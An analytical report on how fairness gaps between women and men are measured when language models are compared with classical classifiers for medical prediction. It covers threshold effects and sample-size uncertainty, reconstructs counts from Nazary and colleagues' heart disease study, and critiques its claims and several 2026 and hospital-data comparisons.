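Many weak models do better than a coin, but the same effect can shrink their gaps. Suppose a program uses a model's answer for a share λ of patients and tosses a coin for the rest. If the coin flags a share c of people, the selection rate, true-positive rate and false-positive rate of each sex all change in the same way:

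new rate = λ × old rate + (1 − λ) × c

Subtracting the women's rate from the men's removes the coin's part:

new gap = λ × old gap

The true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate measures how well the model separates ill people from healthy ones, and it also shrinks by the factor λ. The table starts with a model that misses 10% of ill men and 20% of ill women and flags 10% of healthy people. The coin flags half of all people.

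| Share of answers from the model (λ) | Ill men missed | Ill women missed | Gap, in points | TPR − FPR, average of both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 10 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 35% | 5 | 0.375 |
| 0.2 | 42% | 44% | 2 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the gap by the last column gives 0.13 in each of the first three rows. This suggests a rough check on published comparisons. If a language model has half the gap of a random forest and also separates ill from healthy people half as well, random errors alone could explain the smaller gap. The check cannot prove that they do, because real models rarely behave like a good model with some predictions replaced by coin tosses. The gap in positive predictive value does not shrink in the same way, because a coin toss gives each sex a positive predictive value equal to the prevalence of the disease in that sex.

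*FairLLaVA* (Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training models that describe medical images, warns that uniformly poor performance can look like fairness. It therefore divides average performance by 1 plus the gap. This score penalises a model that guesses at random, but it can also favour a model that is worse for both sexes. A model that detects 90% of ill men and 60% of ill women scores 0.75/1.30 = 0.577. A model that detects 58% of each scores 0.580, although it misses more women and more men. A single combined score therefore cannot replace separate error rates for women and men.

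### A low threshold can hide a gap

The same model can have a large or a tiny gap depending on its threshold. The model in the next table separates people with the disease from people without it better among men (AUROC 0.92) than among women (0.86). The table's figures assume bell-shaped risk scores and the same false-positive rate in both sexes.

| Healthy people flagged | Ill men flagged | Ill women flagged | Gap, in points |
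|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 16% | 7% | 9 |
| 4% | 60% | 40% | 20 |
| 16% | 84% | 69% | 15 |
| 50% | 98% | 93% | 4 |
| 84% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 0.5 |

In the last row, the model flags almost everyone, so there is hardly any room for a difference. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, give a formula for how much room there is:

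lowest possible sensitivity in women = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / women's share of the patients

One chest X-ray product had an average sensitivity of 84%, and women made up 47% of the patients. If it detected every ill man, its sensitivity in women could be as low as 66%. This assumes that women also made up 47% of the ill patients, which would not hold if prevalence differed between women and men. Higher overall sensitivity leaves less room for a gap. If it is 98% and half of the ill patients are women, sensitivity in women cannot be below 96%. Gemini's zero-shot heart disease predictions left similarly little room for a gap in missed disease, because they caught 14 of 15 ill people, though they also flagged 11 of 15 healthy ones.

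Researchers should therefore compare models at the same overall sensitivity, or with the same number of false alarms. Even if the language model answers only yes or no, they can move the forest's threshold until it detects the same share of ill people, then count the women and men each model misses. Ideally, they would choose the threshold using separate patients. They can also plot both error rates for each sex across all thresholds. A review in *The Lancet Digital Health*, summarised in cancer.fr's *Dépistage, diagnostic, pronostic* (2026), found that research on fairness in clinical prediction relies too heavily on measures that depend on a threshold.

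Different thresholds can also exaggerate a loss. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), adjusting a model's decisions after training appeared to lower accuracy for the worst-off group by 13.3 percentage points. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to ill and healthy people, fell by only 3.2 points, so most of the apparent harm came from a shift in threshold. But balanced accuracy still depends on the threshold. For the men in the table above, it falls from 84% in the third row to 58% in the last.

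### Few ill people make gaps uncertain

The uncertainty of a gap in true-positive rates depends on how many ill people the test includes. Healthy patients do not help, however many there are. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary from one sample of patients to another, is

standard error = √(men's TPR × (1 − men's TPR) / number of ill men + women's TPR × (1 − women's TPR) / number of ill women)

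The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 times the standard error. In the table, the assumed true rate is 0.8 for both sexes, so any gap the test finds is due to chance.

| Ill people of each sex | 95% margin, in points | Average size of a chance gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | ±29 | 12 |
| 50 | ±16 | 6 |
| 100 | ±11 | 5 |
| 250 | ±7 | 3 |
| 490 | ±5 | 2 |

At a prevalence of 10%, a study must test about 4,900 women to find 490 who are ill. Adding more men cannot make up for having too few women, since the margin of error is still 11 points with 50 ill women and 1,000 ill men.

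Detecting a gap reliably requires even more patients, according to the usual sample-size formula, which *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) applies to fairness measures. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points, a study needs about 1,000 ill people of each sex. Testing demographic parity requires fewer people because it uses every patient, not only those who are ill. In the tutorial's example of income prediction, detecting an 11-point gap in true-positive rates takes 1,379 people, while detecting a 9-point parity gap takes 855.

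With very few patients, a serious gap can disappear by chance. Suppose a model detects 85% of ill men and 70% of ill women, and the test includes 15 ill people of each sex. In about a third of such tests, the numbers of women and men detected will differ by at most one. With only one ill woman and one ill man, half of the possible results give a gap of zero. In *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) listed all 553 million possible error tables for 56 patients and found that equal opportunity is more sensitive than the accuracy gap to the share of people who are ill.

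Chance also creates gaps. An absolute gap cannot be negative, so random differences in either direction push its average above zero, as the last column of the table shows. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) show in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that many common measures of performance differences between groups are statistically biased, which can mislead, especially when some groups are small. When they corrected for this bias in one real dataset, differences that had seemed statistically significant no longer were. Small samples can therefore make either the language model or the forest look unfair.

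A bootstrap interval, calculated by repeatedly resampling the test patients and recalculating the gap, can fail to show how uncertain the gap is. According to *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), such intervals are unreliable for extremely small samples. For example, if a model detects all eight ill women in a test, every resample of those women gives a detection rate of 100%, so the bootstrap shows no uncertainty in that rate. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for small samples, runs from about 68% to 100%.

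### What 250 cases per sex can establish

The pneumonia study *Explainable AI for chest radiographs* shows how uncertain a small gap can be even in a fairly large test. The study averaged the predictions of a neural network trained five times and tested the result on 1,000 X-rays, with 250 ill and 250 healthy patients of each sex. It used one threshold for everyone, chosen on separate patients. The network detected 205 of the ill men (82%) and 200 of the ill women (80%). The 95% interval for this 2-point gap ranges from a detection rate 9 points lower for women than for men to one 5 points higher.

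The observed gap in sensitivity is smaller than the average gap expected by chance in a test of this size, so it is no evidence of unequal sensitivity. But the network ranked women less accurately, with an AUROC of 0.837 compared with 0.882 for men (95% interval for the difference 0.002 to 0.091). At the chosen threshold, the lower accuracy for women appeared mainly as more false alarms, with 73 among the healthy women and 55 among the healthy men.

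A result that is not statistically significant does not show that a model is fair. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) points out that even the hypothesis of perfect fairness is hard to reject for very small groups. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* (Watson, Malik and colleagues, 2026) recommends equivalence tests, in which researchers decide in advance how large a difference they would accept and conclude that the model is fair only if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies within that margin. The pneumonia network's interval runs from about −4 to 8 points, so the network would pass with a margin of 10 points and fail with a margin of 5.

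Choosing the margin requires medical judgement. Watson and colleagues use the four-fifths rule for their calculations but warn against adopting it without thought. A model that detects 95 of 100 cancers in one group and 76 of 100 in another just meets the rule, yet it misses 19 more cancers in the second group. Watson and colleagues suggest that a limit of 5 additional missed cancers per 100 might be more acceptable.

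The number of patients a study needs also depends on whether it compares ratios of detected cases or missed cases, although both describe the same errors. In Watson and colleagues' standard example, a quarter of patients are in the disadvantaged group, prevalence is 25% and true sensitivity is 75%. An 80% chance of demonstrating equal sensitivity then requires about 1,200 patients, while the same chance of demonstrating equal false-negative rates, with the same ratio limits, requires about 11,100. At a prevalence of 1%, even the sensitivity comparison requires about 30,700 patients.

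Few medical studies report results for each sex or are large enough to compare them. Walston and colleagues reviewed 545 validation studies of commercial radiology products. Among studies whose patients could be of either sex, 366 recorded patients' sex, but only 59 of those gave results for each sex, and 14 of 21 tuberculosis datasets may have been too small to analyze by sex. In simulated patients, *KAISEN* found that statistical significance depended more on a gap's size relative to the smallest detectable gap than on its size alone. It notes that an audit that finds nothing can look the same whether the model is fair or the group is too small.

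A comparison between two models' gaps is even less certain. If 490 ill people of each sex give each model's gap a margin of error of 5 points, the difference between the two gaps has a margin of about 7 points when the models' errors are independent, and a smaller one when both models tend to miss the same patients. A significant gap for the forest and a non-significant one for the language model do not show that the two gaps differ.

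### Equal numbers of ill and healthy women and men

Researchers sometimes build a test set with equal numbers of ill women, healthy women, ill men and healthy men. Half of each sex is then ill, so the selection rate is the average of the true-positive and false-positive rates. The parity gap becomes

parity gap = ½ × |(men's TPR − women's TPR) + (men's FPR − women's FPR)|

The model in the earlier example detects 80% of ill people and flags 10% of healthy people in both sexes. When 30% of the men and 10% of the women were ill, its parity gap was 14 points. In the rebalanced set, it flags 45% of each sex, so the gap is zero. The apparent conflict between demographic parity and equalised odds disappears in this set, but it will return when the model is used on ordinary patients.

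The true-positive and false-positive rates stay the same on average if researchers pick patients at random within each of the four groups. Removing healthy women cannot change the share of ill women the model detects, but adding artificial patients can, as the liver and heart experiments suggest. Removing patients to balance the groups also wastes data, because the smallest group limits the size of the others. If a dataset has only 50 ill women, the test can keep only 50 ill men, and the gap in missed disease has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points.

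In a rebalanced set, opposite error gaps can cancel out in the parity gap, which is the difference between the shares of women and men flagged. The pneumonia network detected 2.0 points more of the ill men but flagged 7.2 points more of the healthy women, so its parity gap was only 2.6 points. After the researchers retrained it to reduce the differences between the sexes, the parity gap shrank to 1.6 points, but the gap in detected disease grew from 2.0 to 5.6 points. The network now missed 35 ill men instead of 45, and 49 ill women instead of 50. These changes could be due to chance, and the threshold also changed slightly, but someone looking only at the parity gap would have thought that women had benefited.

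A test set in which half the patients are ill also understates how many of the flagged patients would be healthy in a clinic where the illness is rarer. In the original test, 73% of the women whom the network flagged had pneumonia. If only 5% of women in a clinic had it, then at the same error rates, about 13% of the women flagged would have it.

### When a weaker but more even model may be better

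A weaker model could still be preferable if it prevents a serious error. A hospital might accept many more false alarms, and even a few more missed men, to avoid sending home many women who are having heart attacks. In the next example, 100 of 1,000 women and 100 of 1,000 men are ill, and a missed case is 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

| | Forest | Language model | Forest with a lower threshold |
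|---|---|---|---|
| Ill men missed | 10 | 15 | 1 |
| Ill women missed | 30 | 15 | 6 |
| False alarms in each sex | 90 | 360 | 360 |
| Total harm to men | 590 | 1,110 | 410 |
| Total harm to women | 1,590 | 1,110 | 660 |

The language model is better for women than the forest at the forest's original threshold. But if the hospital can tolerate 360 false alarms in each sex, it can also lower the forest's threshold. If the scores follow a bell curve, the forest then misses fewer women and fewer men than the language model. The forest still has a gap of 5 points between women and men, while the language model has none, but few women would choose the language model for that reason.

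Lowering the threshold will not always work. If the forest gives some ill women the same very low risk as most healthy women, a threshold low enough to catch them would flag nearly everybody. A language model that detected the disease in those women could be valuable even if it were less accurate overall. It might also be useful where a hospital has no labelled records to train a forest on.

To justify choosing the language model, researchers would have to show that it misses fewer ill women than the forest does with the same number of false positives, and that the improvement is larger than chance would explain. They would also have to report any additional harm to men. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends reporting net benefit, which is the number of true positives minus a weighted number of false positives, divided by the number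 of patients. With a weight of 1/50 for each false positive, the net benefit per 1,000 women is 68 for the original forest, 78 for the language model and 87 for the forest with a lower threshold. Calculating net benefit separately for men would show whether they are worse off when women gain. Watson and colleagues regard the final choice between performance and fairness as an ethical one that statistics cannot settle.

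### A checklist for reading a comparison

- Find the true-positive and false-positive rates of each sex before looking at any gap. Check that the language model misses fewer women and does not merely miss more men.
- Count the ill women and ill men in the test. With fewer than 250 of each, a gap in true-positive rates near 0.8 has a margin of more than 7 points.
- Compare the models at the same sensitivity or the same number of false alarms. If the language model gives only yes-or-no answers, the classical model's threshold should move to match it.
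- Look for a confidence interval on the difference between the two models' gaps, calculated on the same patients.
- If the researchers rebalanced the test set, recalculate the parity gap and positive predictive value with the prevalence in the clinic.

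## Did language models narrow the gap in heart disease prediction?

Nazary and colleagues give two different answers. In the full text of *XAI4LLM*, dated June 2024, they found GPT-3.5 generally more biased between women and men than classical models trained on the same heart records. In an abstract revised in July 2025, they write that language models narrowed disparities "by an order of magnitude", or about tenfold. The 2024 tables, which are detailed enough to work out how many women and men each model flagged, offer little support for the later claim. GPT-3.5 did flag women and men at more similar rates than XGBoost, but mainly because it flagged nearly everybody, and only two of the women in the test were ill.

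### Twenty prompts and four trained models

Nazary and colleagues used the 920 UCI heart records, 78% of which describe men. At least one value was missing from 621 records, and they filled the gaps with values from the most similar patients. They trained a random forest, XGBoost, LightGBM and a small neural network, and compared these with GPT-3.5 on 92 of the patients.

GPT-3.5 received each patient's data in one of two styles. The "numerical conversational" style gave one value per short message, such as the patient's age or the code for chest pain. The narrative style described the whole case in one long paragraph. GPT-3.5 had to answer directly for some prompts and reason step by step first for others.

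Most prompts also contained hints from the trained models. Nazary and colleagues sorted the table's columns into high, medium and low importance, based on how much a model relied on each one, and listed the leading columns in the prompt. In one list, the key factors are chest pain type, cholesterol, maximum heart rate and a change in the heart tracing called ST depression. The list gives no cut-offs, so GPT-3.5 still had to determine what counts as high cholesterol. But the models were trained on labelled patients, so these "zero-shot" prompts used information from local records even though they contained no solved examples.

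The 20 zero-shot prompts combined five hint options (hints from one of the four classical models, or none) with two styles and two ways of answering. The table shows the four classical models, the most accurate prompt and the prompt that found the most ill people. The last row gives calculated results for a program that flags everyone.

| Model | Accuracy | True-positive rate (recall) | Positive predictive value |
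|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 90% | 94% | 89% |
| LightGBM | 89% | 92% | 89% |
| Random forest | 85% | 88% | 85% |
| Neural network | 82% | 84% | 83% |
| GPT-3.5, narrative, direct answer, XGBoost hints | 73% | 75% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5, conversational, direct answer, random forest hints | 62% | 98% | 60% |
| Flagging everyone | 55% | 100% | 55% |

Even the best prompt was less accurate than the weakest classical model. Without hints, GPT-3.5 classified 58% to 66% of patients correctly. Hints did not help consistently. In the narrative style with direct answers, hints from XGBoost raised accuracy from 66% to 73%, but hints from LightGBM lowered it to 50%.

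### What the 2024 gender results show

Nazary and colleagues report results by sex only for the conversational style, so the most accurate prompt has no such results. They tested eight conversational prompts with hints, first without solved examples and then with 16. The ranges below cover all of these tests and the four classical models.

| Gap in | Classical models | GPT-3.5, zero-shot | GPT-3.5, 16 examples |
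|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 0.06–0.16 | 0.02–0.42 | 0.00–0.26 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.35–0.42 | 0.47–0.62 | 0.38–0.55 |
| Accuracy | 0.01–0.07 | 0.02–0.37 | 0.01–0.29 |

From these figures, Nazary and colleagues conclude that classical models tend to have less bias in true-positive rate and accuracy, though some prompts did better than the classical models. They single out a prompt that told GPT-3.5 to reason step by step with LightGBM hints, and take its accuracy gap of 0.02 as a sign that such reasoning makes the model fairer. But with this prompt, GPT-3.5 classified only 61% of the men and 63% of the women correctly, and it missed 37% of the men with heart disease. LightGBM itself had the same accuracy gap and classified 90% of the men and 88% of the women correctly.

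The accuracy gaps also depend heavily on prevalence. Most of the men in the test were ill and most of the women were healthy, so a program that flagged everyone would be right about most men and wrong about most women. This explains the largest accuracy gap in the table, 0.37, which came from the prompt that found 98% of the ill patients.

### Rebuilding the numbers of women and men

The published results don't include selection rates or false-positive rates, but the underlying counts can be reconstructed from the metrics they do include. The women's true-positive rates are all 0.5 or 1, and their accuracies are all multiples of 1/16. Together with the predictive values, these figures suggest that there were 16 women, two of whom had heart disease. The men's rates are consistent with 76 men, 49 of whom had heart disease.

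XGBoost's true-positive rate for men was 0.939, so it flagged 0.939 × 49 = 46 of the 49 ill men. Its positive predictive value for men was 0.920, so it flagged 46 / 0.920 = 50 men altogether, including four of the 27 healthy ones. The next table compares XGBoost with GPT-3.5 when given the zero-shot prompt that included random forest hints and asked for a direct answer.

| | XGBoost: men | XGBoost: women | GPT-3.5: men | GPT-3.5: women |
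|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 46 of 49 | 2 of 2 | 48 of 49 | 2 of 2 |
| Healthy and flagged | 4 of 27 | 2 of 14 | 23 of 27 | 11 of 14 |
| Selection rate | 50/76 = 0.66 | 4/16 = 0.25 | 71/76 = 0.93 | 13/16 = 0.81 |
| True-positive rate | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| False-positive rate | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

These counts are reconstructed from rounded rates; Nazary and colleagues did not publish them. The same totals reproduce every row of their gender results. The one discrepancy is that their overall results imply the random forest was right about 78 patients, while the gender results imply 81.

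XGBoost has a demographic parity gap of 0.41 and an equalised odds gap of 0.06, compared with 0.12 and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged 11 of the 14 healthy women and XGBoost wrongly flagged two, yet GPT-3.5 would look much fairer if only demographic parity were measured. If both models were equally prone to false alarms in women, a difference this large in false alarms would occur in at most about 2% of such tests. The other seven zero-shot prompts each produced between 6 and 11 false alarms among the healthy women, also more than XGBoost.

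### Better predictions widened the parity gap

In this test set, 64% of the men and 12.5% of the women were ill. A perfect model would therefore have a parity gap of 0.52, and XGBoost's gap of 0.41 is what we would expect from a good but imperfect model. GPT-3.5's gap is smaller because it barely distinguished ill from healthy people. Averaged over the two sexes, its true-positive rate exceeded its false-positive rate by 0.17, compared with 0.82 for XGBoost. This difference is about a fifth of XGBoost's, while GPT-3.5's parity gap is about a third of XGBoost's, so weaker prediction alone could account for the whole reduction.

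The other prompts follow the same pattern, as these reconstructed figures show.

| Model | Parity gap | Equalised odds gap | Ill men missed, of 49 | Healthy women flagged, of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.41 | 0.06 | 3 | 2 |
| LightGBM | 0.39 | 0.08 | 4 | 2 |
| Random forest | 0.38 | 0.10 | 5 | 2 |
| Neural network | 0.38 | 0.16 | 8 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5, direct, LightGBM hints | 0.00 | 0.18 | 9 | 10 |
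| GPT-3.5, step by step, random forest hints | 0.02 | 0.29 | 14 | 9 |
| GPT-3.5, direct, LightGBM hints, 16 examples | 0.16 | 0.08 | 4 | 8 |

With hints from LightGBM and no solved examples, GPT-3.5 predicted heart disease for exactly three-quarters of both the men and the women. This satisfied demographic parity, but the model missed nine ill men and raised false alarms for ten of the 14 healthy women. With 16 solved examples in the prompt, it missed fewer ill men and raised fewer false alarms, but its parity gap grew from zero to 0.16.

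On these patients, a small parity gap was mostly a sign of poor prediction. With all eight prompts, adding the examples raised accuracy by between 7 and 10 percentage points and widened the parity gap. The most accurate of the four classical models also had the largest parity gap of the four.

None of the 16 combinations of prompt and examples gave the language model a smaller equalised odds gap than XGBoost. The prompt with random forest hints came closest. Its false-positive rates were similar for women and men because both were around 80%.

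### Two ill women

All four classical models flagged both women with heart disease. GPT-3.5 flagged both in 13 of the 16 combinations and only one in the other three. Two cases are too few to show that any model detects heart disease well in women. Even for a model that flagged both, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true-positive rate runs from 16% to 100%.

A model with a serious weakness could easily pass such a test. A forest that misses a quarter of ill women, like the one Straw and colleagues trained on coronary disease data, would still identify both of these women 56% of the time (0.75 × 0.75).

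Having only two ill women also affects what the gap in true-positive rates means. Whenever a model finds both, the women's rate is 100%, and the gap is the share of ill men it misses. XGBoost's gap of 0.06 represents three missed men, and the neural network's gap of 0.16 represents eight. These gaps favour women, but they are almost no evidence of whether a model overlooks ill women. When GPT-3.5 missed one of the two women, their rate fell to 50% and the gap could be much larger. The largest gap in the study, 0.42, would have been 0.08 if the model had flagged the other woman.

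Nazary and colleagues nevertheless write that language models had an "unexpectedly higher recall" for women, the underrepresented group, and suggest that this might help reduce historical disparities in health care. GPT-3.5's recall was often higher for women than for men, but so was that of every classical model. The classical models detected both women with heart disease, so GPT-3.5 could at best match their recall for women.

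The dataset could have supported a better test. The study's percentages imply that it includes about 54 ill women. GPT-3.5 could have assessed all 920 patients with a zero-shot prompt without hints, since that needs no training. The classical models could also have covered every patient through cross-validation, in which researchers divide the patients into, say, ten groups, train a model on nine, predict the tenth, and repeat until every patient has a prediction from a model that never trained on them. If the true-positive rate was around 90% in both sexes, the gap between women and men would have had a margin of error of 8 to 9 points. That is still wide, but each ill woman's prediction would have changed the women's rate by about 2 points instead of 50.

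### The case for high recall

Nazary and colleagues argue that overlooking heart disease is worse than suspecting it in a healthy person, so a screening model should have high recall even if it raises more false alarms. They therefore judge models partly by the F3 score, which combines recall with positive predictive value and favours recall. Written in terms of patients, the formula is

F3 = 10 × true positives / (10 × true positives + 9 × false negatives + false positives)

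A missed case thus counts nine times as much as a false alarm. GPT-3.5 with random forest hints scored 0.921, compared with 0.936 for XGBoost, 0.918 for LightGBM, 0.879 for the random forest and 0.841 for the neural network. Based on these scores, Nazary and colleagues describe the language models' cost-sensitive accuracy as comparable or superior to that of classical models.

Their principle is sound, but the F3 score is a poor way to apply it here. Of the 92 test patients, 51 were ill, so a program that flagged everyone would have 51 true positives, 41 false positives and no false negatives. Its F3 score would be 510 / 551 = 0.926, higher than the scores of GPT-3.5 and three of the four classical models. Nazary and colleagues included a baseline that flagged 90% of patients at random, which scored 0.795, but not one that flagged everyone.

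Whatever the relative weight of missed cases and false alarms, GPT-3.5 does more harm than XGBoost, flagging everyone, or both. XGBoost missed three ill people and raised six false alarms, while GPT-3.5 missed one and raised 34. If a missed case is w times as bad as a false alarm, the total harm is 3w + 6 for XGBoost, w + 34 for GPT-3.5 and 41 for flagging everyone. XGBoost therefore does less harm than GPT-3.5 when w is below 14, and flagging everyone does less harm than GPT-3.5 when w is above 7.

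The trade-off also differed between the sexes. Among the men, GPT-3.5 found two more ill patients than XGBoost but raised 19 more false alarms, which could be worthwhile if a missed case is at least ten times as bad as a false alarm. Among the women, it found no additional cases and raised nine more false alarms, which might have led to unnecessary angiograms for those nine women.

Only one of GPT-3.5's 20 zero-shot prompts found more ill people than XGBoost. Average recall across all 20 was 78%, compared with 90% for the classical models. Picking the best of 20 prompts on the same 92 patients used to score them tends to exaggerate that prompt's performance. XGBoost could probably have found more of the ill men too if Nazary and colleagues had lowered its threshold.

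### The revised claim of a tenfold reduction

The July 2025 abstract adds diabetes to heart disease and reverses the emphasis of the earlier text, which listed "LLMs being more biased than ML models" among its findings. Only the revision's abstract was available, because the web page labelled version 4 still contains the June 2024 text, which has no diabetes results. The revised abstract's claim may rest on new experiments, in which case the older figures cannot refute it.

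A tenfold reduction in the gap might mean little in the 2024 test, because each ill man accounts for 2 points of the men's true-positive rate. A tenth of XGBoost's 6-point gap would be 0.6 points, and a tenth of the neural network's 16-point gap would be 1.6 points. Both are less than the 2 points for one man, so a model that found both ill women could achieve a tenfold reduction only by finding every ill man as well.

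GPT-3.5 flagged all 51 ill patients in two setups, both with 16 examples and a direct answer. With hints from the neural network, it also flagged 22 of the 27 healthy men and 8 of the 14 healthy women. With hints from XGBoost, it flagged 21 healthy men and 9 healthy women. The gap in true-positive rates was zero in both setups, smaller than any classical model's. But the equalised odds gaps were 0.24 and 0.13, both larger than XGBoost's 0.06, because GPT-3.5 flagged healthy men more often than healthy women.

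If the revised result is of this kind, the language model narrowed the gap by flagging most people as having heart disease. The result would be much stronger evidence than anything in the 2024 text if it came from more women with heart disease and held at similar false-positive rates.

### Newer language models, but no results by sex

Three heart disease comparisons from 2026 use newer language models. All include sex among the inputs, but none reports separate error rates for women and men.

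The largest study, *Integrating Machine Learning Ensembles and Large Language Models for Heart Disease Prediction* (Amin, Ahmmod and colleagues, 2026), tested ten language models on a merged collection of 1,190 heart records. Zero-shot accuracy ranged from 64% for Nemotron Nano to 81% for Qwen 3 Coder, with GPT-5 at 77%. CatBoost and the random forest each classified about 92% of patients correctly. Adding solved examples to the prompt often made the language models less accurate, and GPT-5's accuracy fell to 53%.

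Part of the classical models' lead may be artificial. The collection combines the 920 records that Nazary and colleagues used with 270 from a dataset called Statlog, which itself comes from the Cleveland records. Many patients therefore probably appear twice, and a classical model may have been tested on some of the same patients it was trained on. The two kinds of model also seem to have been tested on different sets of patients. CatBoost's accuracy is consistent with a test set of 238 patients, a fifth of the collection, while the language models' percentages are consistent with all 1,190.

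If so, Amin and colleagues already have predictions from ten language models for every ill woman in these records. Sorting those predictions by sex would give a far better estimate than two patients can. For the classical models, a fifth of the collection would include only about 14 ill women if it had the same mix of sexes as the 920 records.

Maliha and Kabir took their patients from a collection of the same size. They tested classical models on a fifth of the records but language models on only 30 patients. Their random forest was 93% accurate and found 94% of the ill people. Zero-shot GPT found about the same share, 14 of 15 ill people, but also flagged 9 of the 15 healthy people, much as GPT-3.5 did in the older study. Perhaps two of the 15 ill people were women, so a breakdown by sex would have had the same weakness as the 2024 results.

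### Rules that treat women and men differently

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Rules for Heart Disease Prediction*, Alaswad, Aljaddouh and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each write a short list of if-then rules. They divided 303 heart patients into a training set of about 242 and a test set of 61, gave the models only the training data, and ran the rules as a computer program on the test patients. A random forest correctly classified about 90% of the test patients, Claude's rules about 80% and GPT-4o's about 71%.

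Written rules make bias easier to study because anyone can read how they use sex. GPT-4o's rules do not include sex. Two of Claude's rules do, and both apply to patients with chest pain code 0 and at least one major vessel visible on an X-ray video of the heart. For these patients, the rules return 1 for women and 0 for men, whatever the other measurements, so every prediction for this group would fail a sex-swap test.

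The labels may be reversed. Alaswad and colleagues define 1 as heart disease, which would mean that the rules predict heart disease for these women and not for the men. But GPT-4o's rules return 0, supposedly healthy, for some patients because they have chest pain during exercise or a large ST depression, both warning signs of heart disease. The rules also use a chest pain code of 0, which isn't in the UCI documentation, so they must come from a recoded copy of the data.

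The published rates are also inconsistent. They imply 29 positive cases among the 61 test patients for the classical models but 33 for the rules, although Alaswad and colleagues describe a single test set. If the label 1 means healthy in the version of the data used for the rules, Claude's rules missed 9 of 28 ill people, not 3 of 33. The two rules about sex would then predict that women are healthy and that men with the same findings are ill. Without error rates for each sex and a check of the labels, readers can't tell from the paper whether Claude's rules detect or miss heart disease in women.

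## What do comparisons on hospital and survey data show?

Hospital records and health surveys cover far more patients than the heart disease data. In two hospital datasets, GPT-4 had smaller fairness gaps than gradient boosting on every measure, but it predicted much worse. In a survey of 17,106 children in Bangladesh, GPT-4o-mini made errors about equally often for girls and boys, but there are no separate results by sex for the random forest it was compared with. Newer language models predict considerably better than GPT-4 did, but there are few published figures on their gender gaps.

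### GPT-4 against gradient boosting in two hospitals

Brown and colleagues tested the models on two prediction tasks. The first was to predict which patients would leave hospital within 24 hours, using 28,880 records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The second was to predict which emergency patients would move to intensive care within 24 hours, using 393,576 records from MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital. They trained CatBoost, a gradient boosting program, on the hospitals' records. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a random sample of 1,500 patients from each dataset, first without examples and then with five example cases with known outcomes, chosen mainly for their similarity to the patient.

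Neither the discharge task nor the intensive care task is diagnostic. A "missed" patient in the discharge task is someone who goes home sooner than predicted, which may disrupt the hospital's bed planning but doesn't mean a disease was missed. The intensive care task is closer to screening, but its labels are based on doctors' decisions and may therefore be biased.

The table gives the AUROC and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and what happened (1 or 0). Lower Brier scores are better.

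| Model | Discharge: AUROC | Discharge: Brier | Intensive care: AUROC | Intensive care: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 0.847 | 0.134 | 0.894 | 0.042 |
| GPT-4 | 0.629 | 0.251 | 0.602 | 0.219 |
| GPT-4, five examples | 0.638 | 0.246 | 0.610 | 0.152 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.537 | 0.384 | 0.517 | 0.060 |
| GPT-3.5, five examples | 0.512 | 0.477 | 0.608 | 0.078 |

Giving every patient a risk of 0.5 would produce a Brier score of 0.25, and GPT-4's predicted risks for discharge scored no better. For intensive care, GPT-3.5 ranked patients barely better than chance but had a Brier score of 0.060, which is possible only if at most about 6% of patients were transferred. The sample of 1,500 therefore probably included fewer than 100 transferred patients, of whom perhaps 50 were women.

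Brown and colleagues compared fairness by race, age and sex on two datasets, using the average absolute odds difference and the demographic parity gap. This gave 12 comparisons, four of them between women and men. GPT-4 was significantly fairer than CatBoost in all 12 when its prompt had no examples, and in 10 when it included examples. GPT-3.5 without examples was fairer than CatBoost in six.

The size of the gap between women and men is harder to find because the article gives only totals across race, age and sex, and a supplement reports the separate comparisons as p-values. A p-value can't show whether GPT-4 reduced a gap from 10 percentage points to 1 or from 3 to 2.

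The p-values are also too small. Brown and colleagues drew 30 bootstrap samples of the predictions, calculated the gaps in each, and ran a t-test as if these were 30 independent results. But every sample reuses the same patients, so drawing more samples adds no information about new patients. The t-test still divides the standard error by √30, which makes it about 5.5 times too small. If two models were equally fair, this test would lead to the false conclusion that GPT-4 is fairer about 38% of the time, compared with 5% for a correct test.

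Twelve results in the same direction are still hard to attribute to chance alone, although they aren't fully independent, because they come from only two groups of patients and the two fairness measures are related. Sample size probably didn't make GPT-4 look fairer either. Small samples tend to inflate absolute gaps, and CatBoost's much narrower confidence intervals suggest that its figures come from the full datasets rather than from samples as small as GPT-4's.

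### Local bias or weak prediction?

Brown and colleagues suggest that CatBoost learned biases from the hospitals' own records, which the GPT models had never seen. They had predicted for this reason that CatBoost would be the least fair model, and they regard the results as confirmation.

The other results fit this explanation less well. GPT-3.5 had no more exposure to the records than GPT-4, but it beat CatBoost in only half of the comparisons. Under this explanation, adding five local examples to the prompt should also have made the language models less fair. GPT-4's wins did fall from 12 to 10 with the examples, but it also had the smallest total gaps of any model on the discharge data. The examples made GPT-3.5 fairer for race and age on the intensive care data.

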